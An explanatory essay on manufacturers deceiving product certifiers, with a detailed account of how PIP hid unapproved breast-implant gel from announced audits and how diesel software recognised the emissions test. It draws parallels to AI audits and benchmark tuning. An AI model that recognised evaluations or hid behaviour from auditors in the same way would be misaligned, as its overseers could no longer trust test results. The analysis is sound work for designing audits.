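# How manufacturers have deceived certifiers, and what it means for AI audits

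## What a certificate takes for granted

In certification, an outside body examines a product, or the company that makes it, and attests that the product meets stated requirements. Someone who receives a breast implant, buys a diesel car or boards an airliner has no practical way to inspect it, so the law often forbids companies to sell such products until a certifier has approved them. The certifier, which may be a government agency or a private firm, sees only a small part of what the manufacturer makes and knows, and depends on the manufacturer for the rest. Some manufacturers have exploited that dependence. Outside auditors of AI systems are in a similar position, since they mostly work from the models and documents that developers choose to show them.

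### How a product gets its certificate

Most certification schemes follow roughly the same sequence, which EU law sets out in unusual detail. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) lists standard procedures, called modules. Lawmakers choose from these for each kind of product, with stricter modules for riskier products.

In the module for examining a design, the manufacturer applies to one certifier of its choice and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. It submits a technical file containing drawings, design calculations, test reports, a list of the standards it has followed and an analysis of the risks. It also supplies one or more specimens for testing, which must be "representative of the production envisaged". The certifier reads the file, checks that the specimen matches it, and tests the specimen or has a laboratory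 do so. If the results are satisfactory, it issues a certificate for the type. In one variant of the module, the certifier judges the design from documents alone.

The factory then has to produce copies of the approved type, and the modules differ considerably in how much checking they require. Under the lightest, the manufacturer declares that its products match the type. A stricter one adds checks at random intervals on samples that an inspector takes at the factory. Under another common arrangement, the certifier approves the manufacturer's quality system (its written procedures for production and inspection) and returns for surveillance audits, which are periodic checks that the manufacturer still follows those procedures. The European Parliament and Council left it to the certifier to decide whether to also arrive unannounced and test products.

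Throughout this time the manufacturer must report any change to the approved type that could affect its conformity. Once the product is on sale, a different body, the state's market surveillance authority, looks for unsafe or non-compliant products on the market and can act against them.

### Who does what in four schemes

In the EU the certifier is a notified body, a private or public organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessment under EU product law. The European Commission describes this work as "a service to manufacturers in an area of public interest", and a manufacturer may pick any body with the right designation, in any member state. *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), by the French medical device regulator Afssaps and the French health ministry's Directorate-General for Health, explains how this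 worked for breast implants. The notified body reviewed the design file and the quality system, then audited the factory about once a year. A manufacturer that wanted to change a raw material had to tell the notified body beforehand. Afssaps could monitor reports of harm, check documents, test products and inspect the factory, but only once the implants were on the market. The directive then in force did not oblige notified bodies to send Afssaps their audit reports unasked. The general framework may soon change, as the Commission has announced reviews of it and of the market surveillance rules under the heading "European product act" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

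In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that cars meet emissions standards. The manufacturer applies for a certificate of conformity for each model year and each test group, a set of similar vehicles that the agency treats as one. According to the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen, the manufacturer's application must include results from tests run to published federal procedures, and must describe and justify every device that can alter how the emission controls work. One certificate then covers every vehicle in the group. The EPA's *Overview of Certification and Compliance for Vehicles and Engines* lists further kinds of testing: the agency's own tests to confirm the manufacturer's data, tests of vehicles from the production line, and tests of privately owned vehicles after some time in service.

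The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, approves design and manufacturing separately. The FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* explains that a type certificate covers the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. A production certificate, for which the agency audits the company's quality system, allows the company to make duplicates of that design. The FAA's *Production Certificates* states that the holder may then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft "without further showing". According to the FAA's *How it Works*, the process opens with a briefing in which the applicant describes the proposed aircraft and its systems, so the regulator first learns about a new design from the company. Much of the later checking is done through delegated certification, in which the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to make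 findings on its behalf.

Certification of construction products in Britain is looser. The best-known certificates come from the British Board of Agrément, a private body. Manufacturers apply to it voluntarily because architects and building inspectors treat its certificates as evidence that a product will satisfy the building regulations if used as described. The Board visits factories, reviews its certificates from time to time, and assesses test reports, often from laboratories the manufacturer has hired. A fire laboratory might therefore burn one test wall, the Board might rely on the laboratory's report, and a local inspector might approve a tower block because of the certificate, without any of them having seen everything the manufacturer had tested.

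### From one specimen to every unit sold

Suppose a certifier tests one unit and the manufacturer goes on to sell a million. The certifier has observed that a particular specimen passed a particular test, that a file of documents looked adequate, and perhaps that the factory was in order on the days when auditors came. The buyer wants to know something else, namely whether the unit in her house is safe. A certificate connects the two by inference, and the inference needs four assumptions:

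1. The product sold is the one tested.
2. It behaves in use as it did in the test.
3. The test record is complete.
4. The maker has disclosed the hazards it knows of.

The first assumption extends the result from the specimen to the version sold to customers, and the second extends it from the laboratory to ordinary use. The third concerns how much a pass is worth, since it means little if the manufacturer obtained it after several undisclosed failures. The fourth concerns whether the certifier tested for the right dangers. The conclusion is reasonable only if all four assumptions are true. Even then it is only probable, because a production line can turn out an occasional faulty unit and everyone can overlook a hazard.

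A hypothetical company designs a plug-in room heater. The safety standard requires a switch that cuts the power if a cloth falls over the heater, before the cloth scorches. The certifier stands a sample upright, runs it at full power for ten minutes and drapes a cloth over it. The switch works, so the company gets its certificate.

The first assumption would be false if, after getting the certificate, the company fitted a cheaper switch that sticks when hot and kept some heaters with the old switch to show the auditors. The test result would still be genuine, but customers could no longer buy the heater that was tested.

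The second assumption can fail even if the company changes no parts. The specimen and the sold heaters are identical, including a chip that controls the power. The standard test always starts with ten unbroken minutes at full power, which hardly ever happens in a home. After exactly that pattern, the chip turns the heat down, which gives the switch time to act. In a living room, without that pattern, the heat stays up and the cloth burns. A heater bought from a shop would also pass the standard test, so testing one would not reveal the problem.

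The third assumption fails if the switch works in only about three heaters out of ten and the company has a laboratory repeat the test until a heater passes, then submits only that report. In five attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83 per cent. A certifier who works from laboratory reports sees one pass and no failures, and has no reason to think the switch is worse than any other.

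In the fourth version, the switch is reliable and the company has handed over every test report. But its engineers have noticed that a heater lying on its back keeps heating under a cloth, because the switch is out of the hot air in that position. The standard has no test for a heater on its back. The engineers leave the problem out of the risk analysis, and the certifier, who doesn't know about it, tests the heater upright.

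In each version the certifier followed the procedure, and the certificate is accurate about the specimen. More testing of the same kind would help little. If the certifier asked the company for five more heaters and repeated the standard test on each, it would almost certainly discover the unreliable switch, but it would still miss the other three faults. The chance that all five heaters would pass despite the unreliable switch is about one in four hundred.

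Existing schemes check some of the four assumptions much better than others. Factory audits and random samples help check the first. Tests of privately owned cars help check the second, provided that the testers do not simply repeat the laboratory cycle. The checks on the last two are weaker. In the EU module for examining a design, the technical file must include test reports and "an adequate analysis and assessment of the risk(s)", but the manufacturer compiles both, and the list of contents does not mention failed or abandoned tests. The European Parliament and Council laid down a general principle that companies are responsible for giving accurate and complete information. A certifier can cite this principle after an omission is discovered, but it does little to expose omissions.

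Certifiers often don't formally vouch for individual products. A notified body that examines a design attests to the design, and one that approves a quality system attests to the system, while the manufacturer declares "on his sole responsibility" that the products conform. But buyers, surgeons and building inspectors treat a certificate as a reason to trust the unit in front of them, and it would be of little use to anyone if it didn't give them one.

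### Four manufacturers and the assumption each one broke

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, mainly broke the first assumption, by filling implants with a different gel from the one it had declared. Volkswagen broke the second with engine software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution properly only during the test. After the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, it emerged that some makers of insulation and cladding had broken mainly the third, by keeping unfavourable fire tests, or awkward details of successful ones, from the people who relied on them. Boeing broke the fourth by giving the FAA an incomplete account of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

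In the insulation cases, the wall that passed the fire test, or the foam in it, could also differ from what the company later sold, which breaks the first assumption as well as the third.

### Why the manufacturer always knows more

EU law openly relies on the manufacturer's superior knowledge. In the preamble to a decision, the European Parliament and Council reasoned that the manufacturer is best placed to assess conformity because it knows in detail how the product is designed and made, and that it alone should therefore be obliged to do so. This is hard to fault on grounds of cost. The company's staff chose the materials, wrote the software, paid the suppliers and saw how the prototypes failed. To know as much, a certifier would have to follow the product's whole development and then stay in the factory, and somebody would have to pay for that.

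Auditors also can't easily close the gap by asking questions. An auditor can request a test report she knows about or follow up on an oddity in a file, but she is unlikely to ask for the results of a test she has no reason to think anyone ran. The manufacturer's staff usually know what she will look at, because the standard is public and the audit is scheduled in advance. Volkswagen's engineers, for instance, could design their software around the official driving cycles because those cycles were published.

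A gap between certificate and product does not by itself show fraud. Each failure of the invented heater could have had an innocent cause, and the fires and the certifier's records would have been the same. A supplier may have substituted the cheaper switch without telling anyone. The chip may turn the heat down after ten minutes to save electricity, and its effect on the test may be accidental. A clerk may have left the bad reports out of the file by mistake, and the engineers may never have thought of laying the heater on its back.

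The real cases had this ambiguity too. When Afssaps found an abnormal number of premature ruptures in PIP implants in late 2009, the cause could have been poor workmanship or fraud. It took an inspection of the factory in March 2010 to establish that the gel was the wrong one. A car that pollutes more on the road than in the laboratory is also ambiguous, because American rules allow some devices that weaken emission controls when the engine needs protection from damage. Deception differs from error in what people inside the company knew and meant to do. Most of the evidence of that is in purchase records, source code, internal messages and employees' memories, and the manufacturer controls access to nearly all of it.

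## What counts as deceiving a certifier

A manufacturer can mislead a certifier without lying, and designing a product around a test does not always mislead the certifier. This section therefore distinguishes five categories: false statements, concealment of material facts, half-truths, falsified evidence, and lawful tuning of a product to its test.

### Lying and other ways to mislead

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. By this definition, a statement can be a lie even if it turns out to be true or nobody believes it. Deceiving is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deception has to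 succeed, but it doesn't require a statement. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can deceive by accident. Many think not, and use "mislead" for the accidental cases.

*Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes Ellin's list of ways to deceive without lying: making true but misleading statements, acting in ways that give a false impression, and withholding information so that someone draws a false conclusion. In certification, these correspond roughly to half-truths, falsified evidence and concealment.

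The invented heater's safety switch works only three times in ten. If the company writes in its application that the switch has never failed, it makes a false statement. If it truthfully writes that the heater passed a laboratory test in May but leaves out four earlier failures, it tells a half-truth. If it fits a better switch to the specimen before the test, it falsifies the evidence. If the rules require a list of failed tests and the company leaves them off, it conceals a material fact, meaning one that could have affected the certifier's decision. But if the standard allows any room temperature from 15 to 25 °C, and the company books a cool morning because cloth scorches more slowly in a cool room, that is lawful tuning, which means choosing whichever option within the rules gives the best result.

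Concealment is the hardest of these to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether keeping someone ignorant counts as deceiving them. For example, hiding a newspaper page can keep someone from learning about an earthquake without necessarily giving them a false belief. A certifier who has never thought about a heater lying on its back might seem to be in the same position.

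The same entry also describes a Californian case in which Eric Meza, a prospective juror, stayed silent and kept his hand down when the court put questions to the group. The court treated his silence as the answer "no" and found him guilty of perjury. Silence can therefore amount to a statement when everyone understands what it means. A company that must list every hazard it knows of is also saying, by ending the list, that it knows of no others. The EU's list of contents for a technical file doesn't mention failed tests, so a file that reports none conveys much less about whether there were any. Whether silence deceives a certifier depends partly on what the certifier was entitled to be told.

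### What American law punishes

Section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime, in any matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, to knowingly and willfully conceal a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device", make a materially false statement, or use a document known to contain one. The maximum prison sentence is normally five years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements of 18 U.S.C. § 1001*, prosecutors must show that the act or statement was material, knowing and willful, and within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency. A lie to a private certifier about something no federal agency handles is outside the statute, although other fraud laws may cover it.

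No clause deals specifically with half-truths. The best-known case on them, *Bronston v. United States* (1973), concerned perjury. A lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one. This was true, but Bronston had also held a personal account. The Supreme Court ruled that a literally true answer was not perjury, however misleading, because the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and pressed him. Courts have since applied similar reasoning to false-statement charges. An auditor who accepts a true answer to a slightly different question may therefore have little legal protection.

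Concealment charges also have a limit. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court threw out an official's concealment convictions because no rule had clearly obliged him to volunteer the facts he left out when he asked for ethics advice. A disclosure duty therefore matters to certifiers beyond the documents it brings in, because without one even a deliberate omission may not be a crime.

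Prosecutors can avoid some of these difficulties by charging conspiracy to defraud the United States. This crime requires an agreement between two or more people to obstruct a lawful government function by dishonest means, and an act by one of them to carry it out. Prosecutors need not show that the government lost money or identify a particular false sentence. The Justice Department brought this charge against both Volkswagen and Boeing. The charge suits deception by a company, where one employee may write the code, another prepare the application and a third answer the regulator's questions. Prosecutors must still prove that the people involved meant to deceive.

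### How carmakers tuned cars to the laboratory

Until 2017 the EU measured new cars' fuel consumption on the New European Driving Cycle, a gentle drive of about 20 minutes on rollers in a laboratory. The rules gave manufacturers many ways to get a low figure. They could begin with a fully charged battery, so that the engine used little fuel recharging it, and run the test near the warm end of the permitted temperature range. They could choose favourable tyres for the track run that determined how much resistance the rollers applied. They could also declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4 per cent below the one they measured.

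The 2018 edition of *From Laboratory to Road*, by the research organisation the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared official fuel consumption figures with real-world records for more than a million cars. It found that real consumption exceeded the official figure by about 8 per cent for cars new in 2001 and by 39 per cent for those new in 2017, and attributed much of the growth to manufacturers' increasing use of the tolerances. Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee found a similar pattern in Dutch fuel-card records in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021). The gap widened sharply after governments tied carbon dioxide limits and taxes to the official ratings. They also estimated that car buyers gained on balance, because gaming the test was cheaper than improving the engine and so kept prices down. The climate policy, however, did not produce the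 savings it had counted on.

On the definitions above, this was mostly not deception of the certifier, because the tolerances were in published rules and approval authorities knew about them. But many buyers who read the official figure in a brochure must have believed something false about their future fuel bills. Lawful tuning can therefore mislead the people a certifier works for without deceiving the certifier. Any fixed public test encourages such tuning, including the benchmarks AI developers use to compare their models.

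An English court has since examined where lawful tuning ends. In London, about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars sued a range of manufacturers, alleging that their cars cut pollution properly only in the laboratory. The judge accepted some tuning as harmless (Cockerill 2026, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*). Some of the cars had a trap that stores nitrogen oxides (NOx) and needs periodic purging. Manufacturers programmed it to purge during the preparatory drive, so it was empty when the test began. She saw nothing wrong with this in itself, because without the purge nobody would know how full the trap was and the test would not be repeatable.

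Ford argued that a carmaker may present itself at its best, as a job applicant does. Cockerill agreed up to a point. If engineers know beforehand that the car would pass on its ordinary settings, giving it better ones for the test is not cheating, and their motive may just be good advertising. She left open whether it would be cheating if the engineers never checked, wrote to each other about how to get an "optimised test mode" through, and experts found only years later that the ordinary settings would have passed. It seems the same software could be lawful or unlawful depending on what its designers knew.

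### Thermal windows

Diesel engines form more NOx, which damages health, when combustion is hot and oxygen is plentiful. Exhaust gas recirculation cuts NOx by feeding some exhaust back into the cylinders, which lowers the combustion temperature but somewhat increases fuel use and soot. Some engine software recirculates fully only within a range of air temperatures, called a thermal window, and reduces or stops recirculation outside it. The official laboratory test took place at 20 to 30 °C, so a car with a window of 15 to 33 °C would recirculate fully in every test but often would not on a winter morning.

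EU law bans defeat devices. The regulation defines these as design elements that sense temperature, speed or another parameter "for the purpose of" adjusting emission controls, and that make the controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. There are a few exceptions, notably where the device is needed to protect the engine from damage or accident and to keep the car safe. The EU Court of Justice has interpreted the ban broadly and the exceptions narrowly, in a series of rulings that Cockerill summarises:

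- In December 2020 it held that a device which detects the approval test and improves emission control during it is a defeat device, even if the same improvement sometimes occurs on the road. Gradual clogging and ageing of the engine are no excuse; only an immediate risk that makes driving hazardous will do.
- In July 2022 it applied the ban to a Volkswagen thermal window that kept emissions within the limits only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. A device that operates for most of the year cannot come under the exception, whatever it protects.
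- In November 2022 it held that even a partial reduction in recirculation counts, in that case one of 15 per cent in cool weather, and that the cost of a better solution does not justify it.
- In March 2023 it held that buyers must be able to claim compensation when a manufacturer was merely negligent.

Manufacturers replied that approval authorities had passed these cars and that thermal windows were common across the industry. They also argued that recirculation can make combustion unstable in very cold air, so every diesel has to reduce it at some point. The claimants' own experts accepted part of this. Manufacturers said that only an imaginary "dream car" would be legal under the EU Court's reading. Some argued that the law bans only devices that recognise the test, as Volkswagen's original software did.

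In July 2026 Cockerill largely accepted that last argument. British courts need not follow EU rulings made after 2020, and she found the 2022 thermal window judgment unreliable. An Austrian court had told the EU judges that diesels had to pass a cold test at −7 °C, but that test did not apply to diesels and did not measure NOx. The parties in that case had also conceded that temperatures below 15 °C were normal, which the manufacturers in London disputed. She admitted that a quick reading of the definition favours the car owners. But a device can only make the controls behave differently relative to some baseline, and she concluded that the only possible baseline was their behaviour in the test. On her reading, a defeat device is therefore one that senses the test or its boundary and "objectively operates with the purpose" of making the controls work better there.

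Thermal windows can still be illegal under this definition. If a manufacturer sets one close to the limits of the test without a good engineering reason, Cockerill would treat it as disguised test recognition. So a court can infer purpose from the design, without a confession or an incriminating email.

She had much fuller evidence than the EU Court, and the mistake about the cold test is clear. But that mistake mainly affects how cold a normal day can be, and much less whether purpose matters. The EU's newer rules are relevant to the question of purpose. They ban "manipulation devices", and she took that name as support for her reading. But the definition covers any design element that "results in" a car appearing compliant in the test and failing to comply on the road.

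By the count of Brick Court Chambers (2026), whose barristers acted for Mercedes, the High Court found one unlawful device out of ten alleged against Mercedes, one out of six against Peugeot-Citroën, and none against Ford, Renault or Nissan. The court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), adds that on a wider reading of the law most of the allegations would still have failed, but each of these manufacturers would have had some unlawful devices. The claimants want to appeal. The court refused to postpone the damages trial against Mercedes (New Law Journal, *Mercedes ‘Dieselgate’ trial given green light*, 2026), and Mercedes has argued that its customers suffered no loss (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*). German courts were still following the EU Court in January 2026, so software that is lawful in England can be unlawful in Germany.

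### Effect or intent

One of the devices that Cockerill found unlawful kept the engine coolant in some Mercedes cars artificially cool during the test. According to Leigh Day (2026), solicitors for some of the claimants, she was not persuaded that it made any practical difference to NOx in the car examined. A thermal window may raise emissions every winter and still be legal in Britain, so a legal device could pollute more than an unlawful one.

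This suggests that a certifier should care about effects and leave intentions to prosecutors. The argument runs as follows:

1. Certificates exist so that people who cannot inspect a product can rely on it.
2. A gap between test and use does those people the same harm whether or not anyone intended it.
3. A certifier can measure the gap, whereas the manufacturer holds most of the evidence of intent.
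4. A certifier that waits for proof of intent will therefore leave many harmful gaps alone, and will favour companies that put little in writing.
5. So a certifier should act on the gap itself.

Intent is useful evidence even to a certifier who cares only about effects, because it helps the certifier judge how far to trust what it has not checked. A gap already found does the same harm whether or not the company intended it. But if the company doctored one report, its other reports deserve less trust, while a company that misjudged the effect of cold weather may be reliable about everything else.

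Measurement is also harder than the argument assumes. In the London case, repeated runs on the same rollers could differ by 10 per cent either way, and some of the disputed functions never switched on in any test. Cockerill considered five ways of deciding whether a device had made emission control less effective and found problems with all of them. Much of the difficulty lay in isolating the effect of one setting in an ageing car. It is easier to show that a whole car pollutes far more on the road than in the laboratory, and for many purposes a certifier needs only that.

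A more serious objection is that penalties and trust have to depend on intent. Few people would want to imprison an engineer for a setting that turned out to work badly in the cold. Cockerill thought it unrealistic that lawmakers who allowed for criminal penalties meant to punish small adjustments with no improper purpose. Withdrawing a company's approvals or publicly calling it a cheat can also do more damage than an honest mistake deserves. Intent is hard to prove, as when a jury acquitted a Boeing pilot accused of deceiving the FAA, but that difficulty helps protect people from being punished for honest mistakes.

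The objection is much weaker against powers to investigate. Ordering a retest, reading the software or asking for the failed results punishes nobody, and a company with an innocent explanation can give it. Requiring proof of intent first would also be circular, since it usually takes an investigation to find any. Investigations cost money and can expose trade secrets, so a certifier needs some threshold for starting one, and that threshold can be a measured effect. Cockerill describes 2017 guidance from the European Commission that works this way. If a car's emissions exceed a set multiple of the limit, the authorities treat it as suspicious and look for a defeat device. Whether a car is above or below the threshold doesn't settle whether it is lawful.

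## Selling a different product from the one approved: PIP breast implants

Intent is much easier to establish at PIP than in the London diesel case, where the judge had to infer it from the software engineers had written. Jean-Claude Mas, a former salesman who founded PIP in the south of France in 1991, admitted to police that he had hidden his raw materials from the certifier because he knew they broke the rules. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012), a Reuters report, draws on hundreds of pages of police transcripts for this and much else, and also on interviews with former employees. Some of the managers questioned by police had a motive to blame Mas, but his admissions agree with their statements on the main points.

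### The approved gel and the substitutes

The design file specified a silicone gel that NuSil, a Californian company, had formulated for medical implants. The implant manufacturer makes the gel by mixing two components, A and B, in a ratio of 3 to 1. Both contain reactive ingredients, including a platinum catalyst. After mixing, the silicone molecules cross-link, meaning they join into a network. The network traps an unreactive oil, and the mixture sets to a gel.

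PIP filled most of its implants with mixtures of its own. It later gave the French regulator Afssaps two recipes, PIP 1 and PIP 2, and said it had switched from the first to the second in 2008. Afssaps and the Directorate-General for Health published an example of each:

| Ingredient | PIP 1 | PIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive silicone oil | 29 kg | 29 kg |
| Vinyl-terminated silicone oil | 1.35 kg | 2.68 kg |
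| Cross-linker for electronics, part A | 350 g | 140 g |
| Cross-linker for electronics, part B | 65 g | 140 g |

The first ingredient is an industrial oil that does not cross-link. It made up about 94 per cent of the PIP 1 example by weight and 91 per cent of the PIP 2 example. The vinyl oil can cross-link if a catalyst is present, and PIP took its catalyst from a two-part product for protecting electronic components. The supplier had designed that product for use on its own and recommended ten parts of A to one of B. PIP used about five to one in PIP 1 and equal parts in PIP 2. Chemists who later analysed the mixtures found little or no cross-linking. The vinyl oil had only thickened them, although according to Sage and colleagues the result looked and felt just like NuSil's gel.

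PIP also changed the shell in mid-2007, leaving out a barrier layer that reduces seepage of the gel.

According to PIP, its smooth and textured implants contained PIP gel from 2001 until production ended in 2010. It switched the microtextured and asymmetrical models to NuSil gel in 2006. Mas told police that about 75 per cent of all implants contained the unapproved gel, but Afssaps and the Directorate-General for Health concluded that nearly all the gels PIP used in those years were non-compliant.

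The factory's records cannot be used to determine for certain what is in a particular implant. PIP had no written procedure for making its own gels, and it concealed the proportions and quantities it had used. Labels are not reliable either, since one sample labelled PIP 1 had the chemical profile of PIP 2. A laboratory has to open the implant and analyse the gel.

### What the auditors examined

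PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company. In October 1997 it approved PIP's quality system, which covered design, manufacture and final inspection (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also certified the implants' design, in March 2004 and again in May 2009. Its auditors did not test implants in a laboratory during their visits.

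After a preliminary visit in October 1996, they carried out twelve audits, which Afssaps and the Directorate-General for Health list:

| Certification audit | Surveillance audits that followed |
|---|---|
| 15–16 July 1997 | 19 October 1998; 18–19 January 2000; 21–22 November 2000; 6 December 2001 |
| 16–18 July 2002 | 24–25 November 2003; 24–26 November 2004; 27–29 March 2006 |
| 4–7 September 2007 | 18–20 February 2009; 25–27 January 2010 |

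Every audit ended in a favourable opinion or a finding that the quality system complied. The audits took 29 days in total over twelve and a half years, and none took place in 1999, 2005 or 2008.

TÜV Rheinland announced its visits ten days ahead. Mas and former managers told police that workers used the time to clear away the cheaper silicones and prepare a version of the company's documents that didn't mention them. One former worker said that all internal communication about the visits was oral, which would have left little for an auditor or a prosecutor to find. The police investigation also concluded that employees removed evidence of the cheap gel before the annual inspections (Rosnoblet and Thomas, 2018, *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*).

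Mas gave two dates for the start of this routine. He said in one interview that staff had hidden the materials since 1997, and in another that in 1993 he had given the order to deceive TÜV. The 1993 date is hard to believe, since the auditors first came in 1996.

PIP also gave the auditors a design dossier, manufacturing instructions and manufacturing records, all for the declared gel, according to TÜV Rheinland's press release *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). The auditors were therefore checking a quality system that existed largely on paper. A former worker told Reuters that Mas worked by trial and error on the gel PIP actually made, and that staff judged how much oil was seeping out by touching the gel and looking at their finger.

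PIP bought some NuSil gel, so it could probably show auditors genuine stock and invoices. But the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, noted that PIP's accounts showed too little approved gel bought for the number of implants produced, and none in 2004. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had access to those accounts. They spent three days at PIP in November 2004 and found its quality system compliant. The certifier had also said that it checked PIP's raw-material records as part of its surveillance, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). A mass balance, which compares purchases with output, might therefore have revealed the shortfall.

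Government inspectors also missed the substitution when they checked the paperwork. Afssaps visited the factory in June 2001, soon after France lifted a ban on silicone implants, and found no filling gel other than NuSil's. By PIP's later account, the company was already filling its smooth and textured implants with something else. Tests on samples that year also gave compliant results. The inspectors did notice a ten per cent error in one batch, where PIP had mixed the two components at 2.7 to 1 instead of the 3 to 1 the supplier specified. Afssaps had the batch withdrawn, PIP blamed a weighing error and promised tighter checks, and in December the agency declared all the deviations resolved.

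According to Mas, independent laboratories tested PIP implants again in 2002 and 2008. One laboratory told Reuters that it had run mechanical tests, such as for resistance to pressure, and the other told Reuters that it had tested for toxicity. An implant can do well in either kind of test without containing the declared gel.

### The saving, and the people who knew

PIP's head of research and development, Thierry Brinon, told police that a litre of NuSil gel cost about €35 and a litre of PIP gel about €5. An average implant took 330 millilitres, so using PIP gel saved €9.90 per implant. That was only about 3 per cent of the roughly €300 that French surgeons paid. But PIP charged about €100 abroad, where the saving was about 10 per cent of the price, and the company depended heavily on exports, especially to South America.

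Investigators estimated that the substitute gel saved PIP nearly €1.2 million in 2009. At a saving of €9.90 per implant, that implies about 120,000 implants that year. Sage and colleagues put PIP's worldwide sales at roughly 300,000 implants, while Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, gives nearly a million for 2001 to 2010. The investigators' estimate fits the higher figure better.

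Many employees knew about the gel. Of seven whom Reuters interviewed, only two said they did not know the company made its own, and three suggested they had kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. But in 2005 the heads of production, quality control and research together asked Mas to fill every implant with NuSil gel. He replied that this was "economically impossible". In 2008 Brinon, whose mother had a PIP implant, refused to develop PIP 2, so Mas gave the task to a worker who had no experience with implants before joining the company. Brinon then ran his own comparison and found that PIP 2 leaked less oil than PIP 1, but both leaked far more than NuSil's gel.

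The head of quality control, Hannelore Font, told police that she eventually refused to approve implants for shipment. Claude Couty, PIP's chief executive and former finance director, took over signing the approvals. Final inspection was part of the quality system that TÜV Rheinland certified. TÜV Rheinland still gave its approval at the January 2010 audit, as it had at earlier ones. The purchasing manager, Nadine Carrodano, told police that she was "close to tears" when it did.

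PIP had to mislead its suppliers as well. Brenntag, a German chemical distributor, sold it silicone oils from 2001 to 2010, and its sales representatives sometimes asked to see the factory. A former worker recalled that Mas received them in his office at least twice and told them the oil was for creams. Brenntag told Reuters that, as far as it knew, PIP's products included wound dressings and other padding. Brenntag therefore knew how much industrial oil PIP bought but had a false idea of its use, and the auditors, who knew what PIP made, never heard about the oil.

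### What laboratories found in the gel

Laboratory tests after the factory closed confirmed that PIP's gels differed chemically from NuSil's and varied widely from batch to batch. Both textured and smooth implants passed the fatigue test, but the shells of textured implants broke before stretching as far as the standard requires, and those of smooth implants were at the limit. Implants made after 2007 released more silicone, probably because they lacked the barrier layer.

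Afssaps injected four gels into the skin of five rabbits. The redness and swelling were still present after 15 days. The agency classed three of the gels as mildly irritant and one as moderately irritant, and none met the standard. A separate test found no toxic effect on cells in culture.

The researchers also tested for genotoxicity, which is damage to genes or chromosomes that can lead to cancer. Extracts of the gels caused none in bacteria. They also caused none in human blood cells, according to a second reading of the slides. In a first experiment on mice, some treated animals had unusually many micronuclei, small bodies in a cell that can indicate chromosome damage, but the difference from untreated mice was not statistically significant. In 2011, Afssaps ordered further experiments with much higher exposure. The results were negative for four batches, one of them NuSil gel, and uncertain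 for two.

These results are only mildly reassuring. The laboratories tested each gel at a single dose, and the second series had to use different batches because PIP had gone into liquidation. Manufacturers ordinarily make every batch to the same recipe, but nobody could show that PIP's batches were alike, so clean results on four batches cast little doubt on the odd results from two others. Afssaps and the Directorate-General for Health concluded that the tests had not identified a specific genotoxic risk but could not rule one out for PIP gel in general.

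Evidence from patients also suggests no added cancer risk. In December 2011 the French National Cancer Institute found no greater risk of breast adenocarcinoma, or of a rare lymphoma that occurs around implants, with PIP implants than with other brands. SCENIHR's *Safety of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) Silicone Breast Implants (2013 update)* (2014), an opinion by the EU's scientific committee on new health risks, likewise reports no association between these cancers and ruptures or local inflammation. The committee found higher concentrations of small ring-shaped silicone molecules in PIP implants than in other brands, but these molecules are non-toxic in standard tests and also occur in women without implants. But it confirmed that PIP implants ruptured earlier and far more often than other brands, and a rupture normally requires another operation.

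French ministers wanted surgeons to offer removal to every woman with an intact implant, and Afssaps supported this because the gels were irritant, variable and of poor quality. SCENIHR saw no convincing reason to remove intact implants routinely and left the decision to each woman and her doctor.

### TÜV Rheinland as a victim, and the convictions

TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it, along with the patients and the health authorities. It says that PIP systematically concealed every sign of the other raw materials, that its own staff never became aware of anything suggesting the implants were non-compliant, and that tracking down fraud was not its job. It filed a criminal complaint against PIP and its managers, and the criminal courts agreed that they had defrauded TÜV Rheinland. French civil courts have disagreed about whether the certifier was also careless.

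TÜV Rheinland also calls the fraud "particularly sophisticated". That seems overstated, since workers moved some containers and prepared false paperwork with ten days' warning. Afssaps and the Directorate-General for Health likewise called the fraud well organised, and doubted that even an unannounced inspection would have exposed it. But TÜV Rheinland and Afssaps had both missed the fraud, so both had an interest in describing it as hard to detect.

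In December 2013 the criminal court in Marseille found Mas and four other executives guilty of fraud and deception. According to ANSM, the successor to Afssaps, the offence was selling implants filled with an oil that was not authorised for medical use and differed from the one Mas had declared to obtain certification. *France upholds jail term for company boss* (Harper, 2016) reports that the court sentenced Mas to four years in prison, the maximum, and fined him €75,000. PIP had saved about that much every three weeks in 2009 by using the substitute gel.

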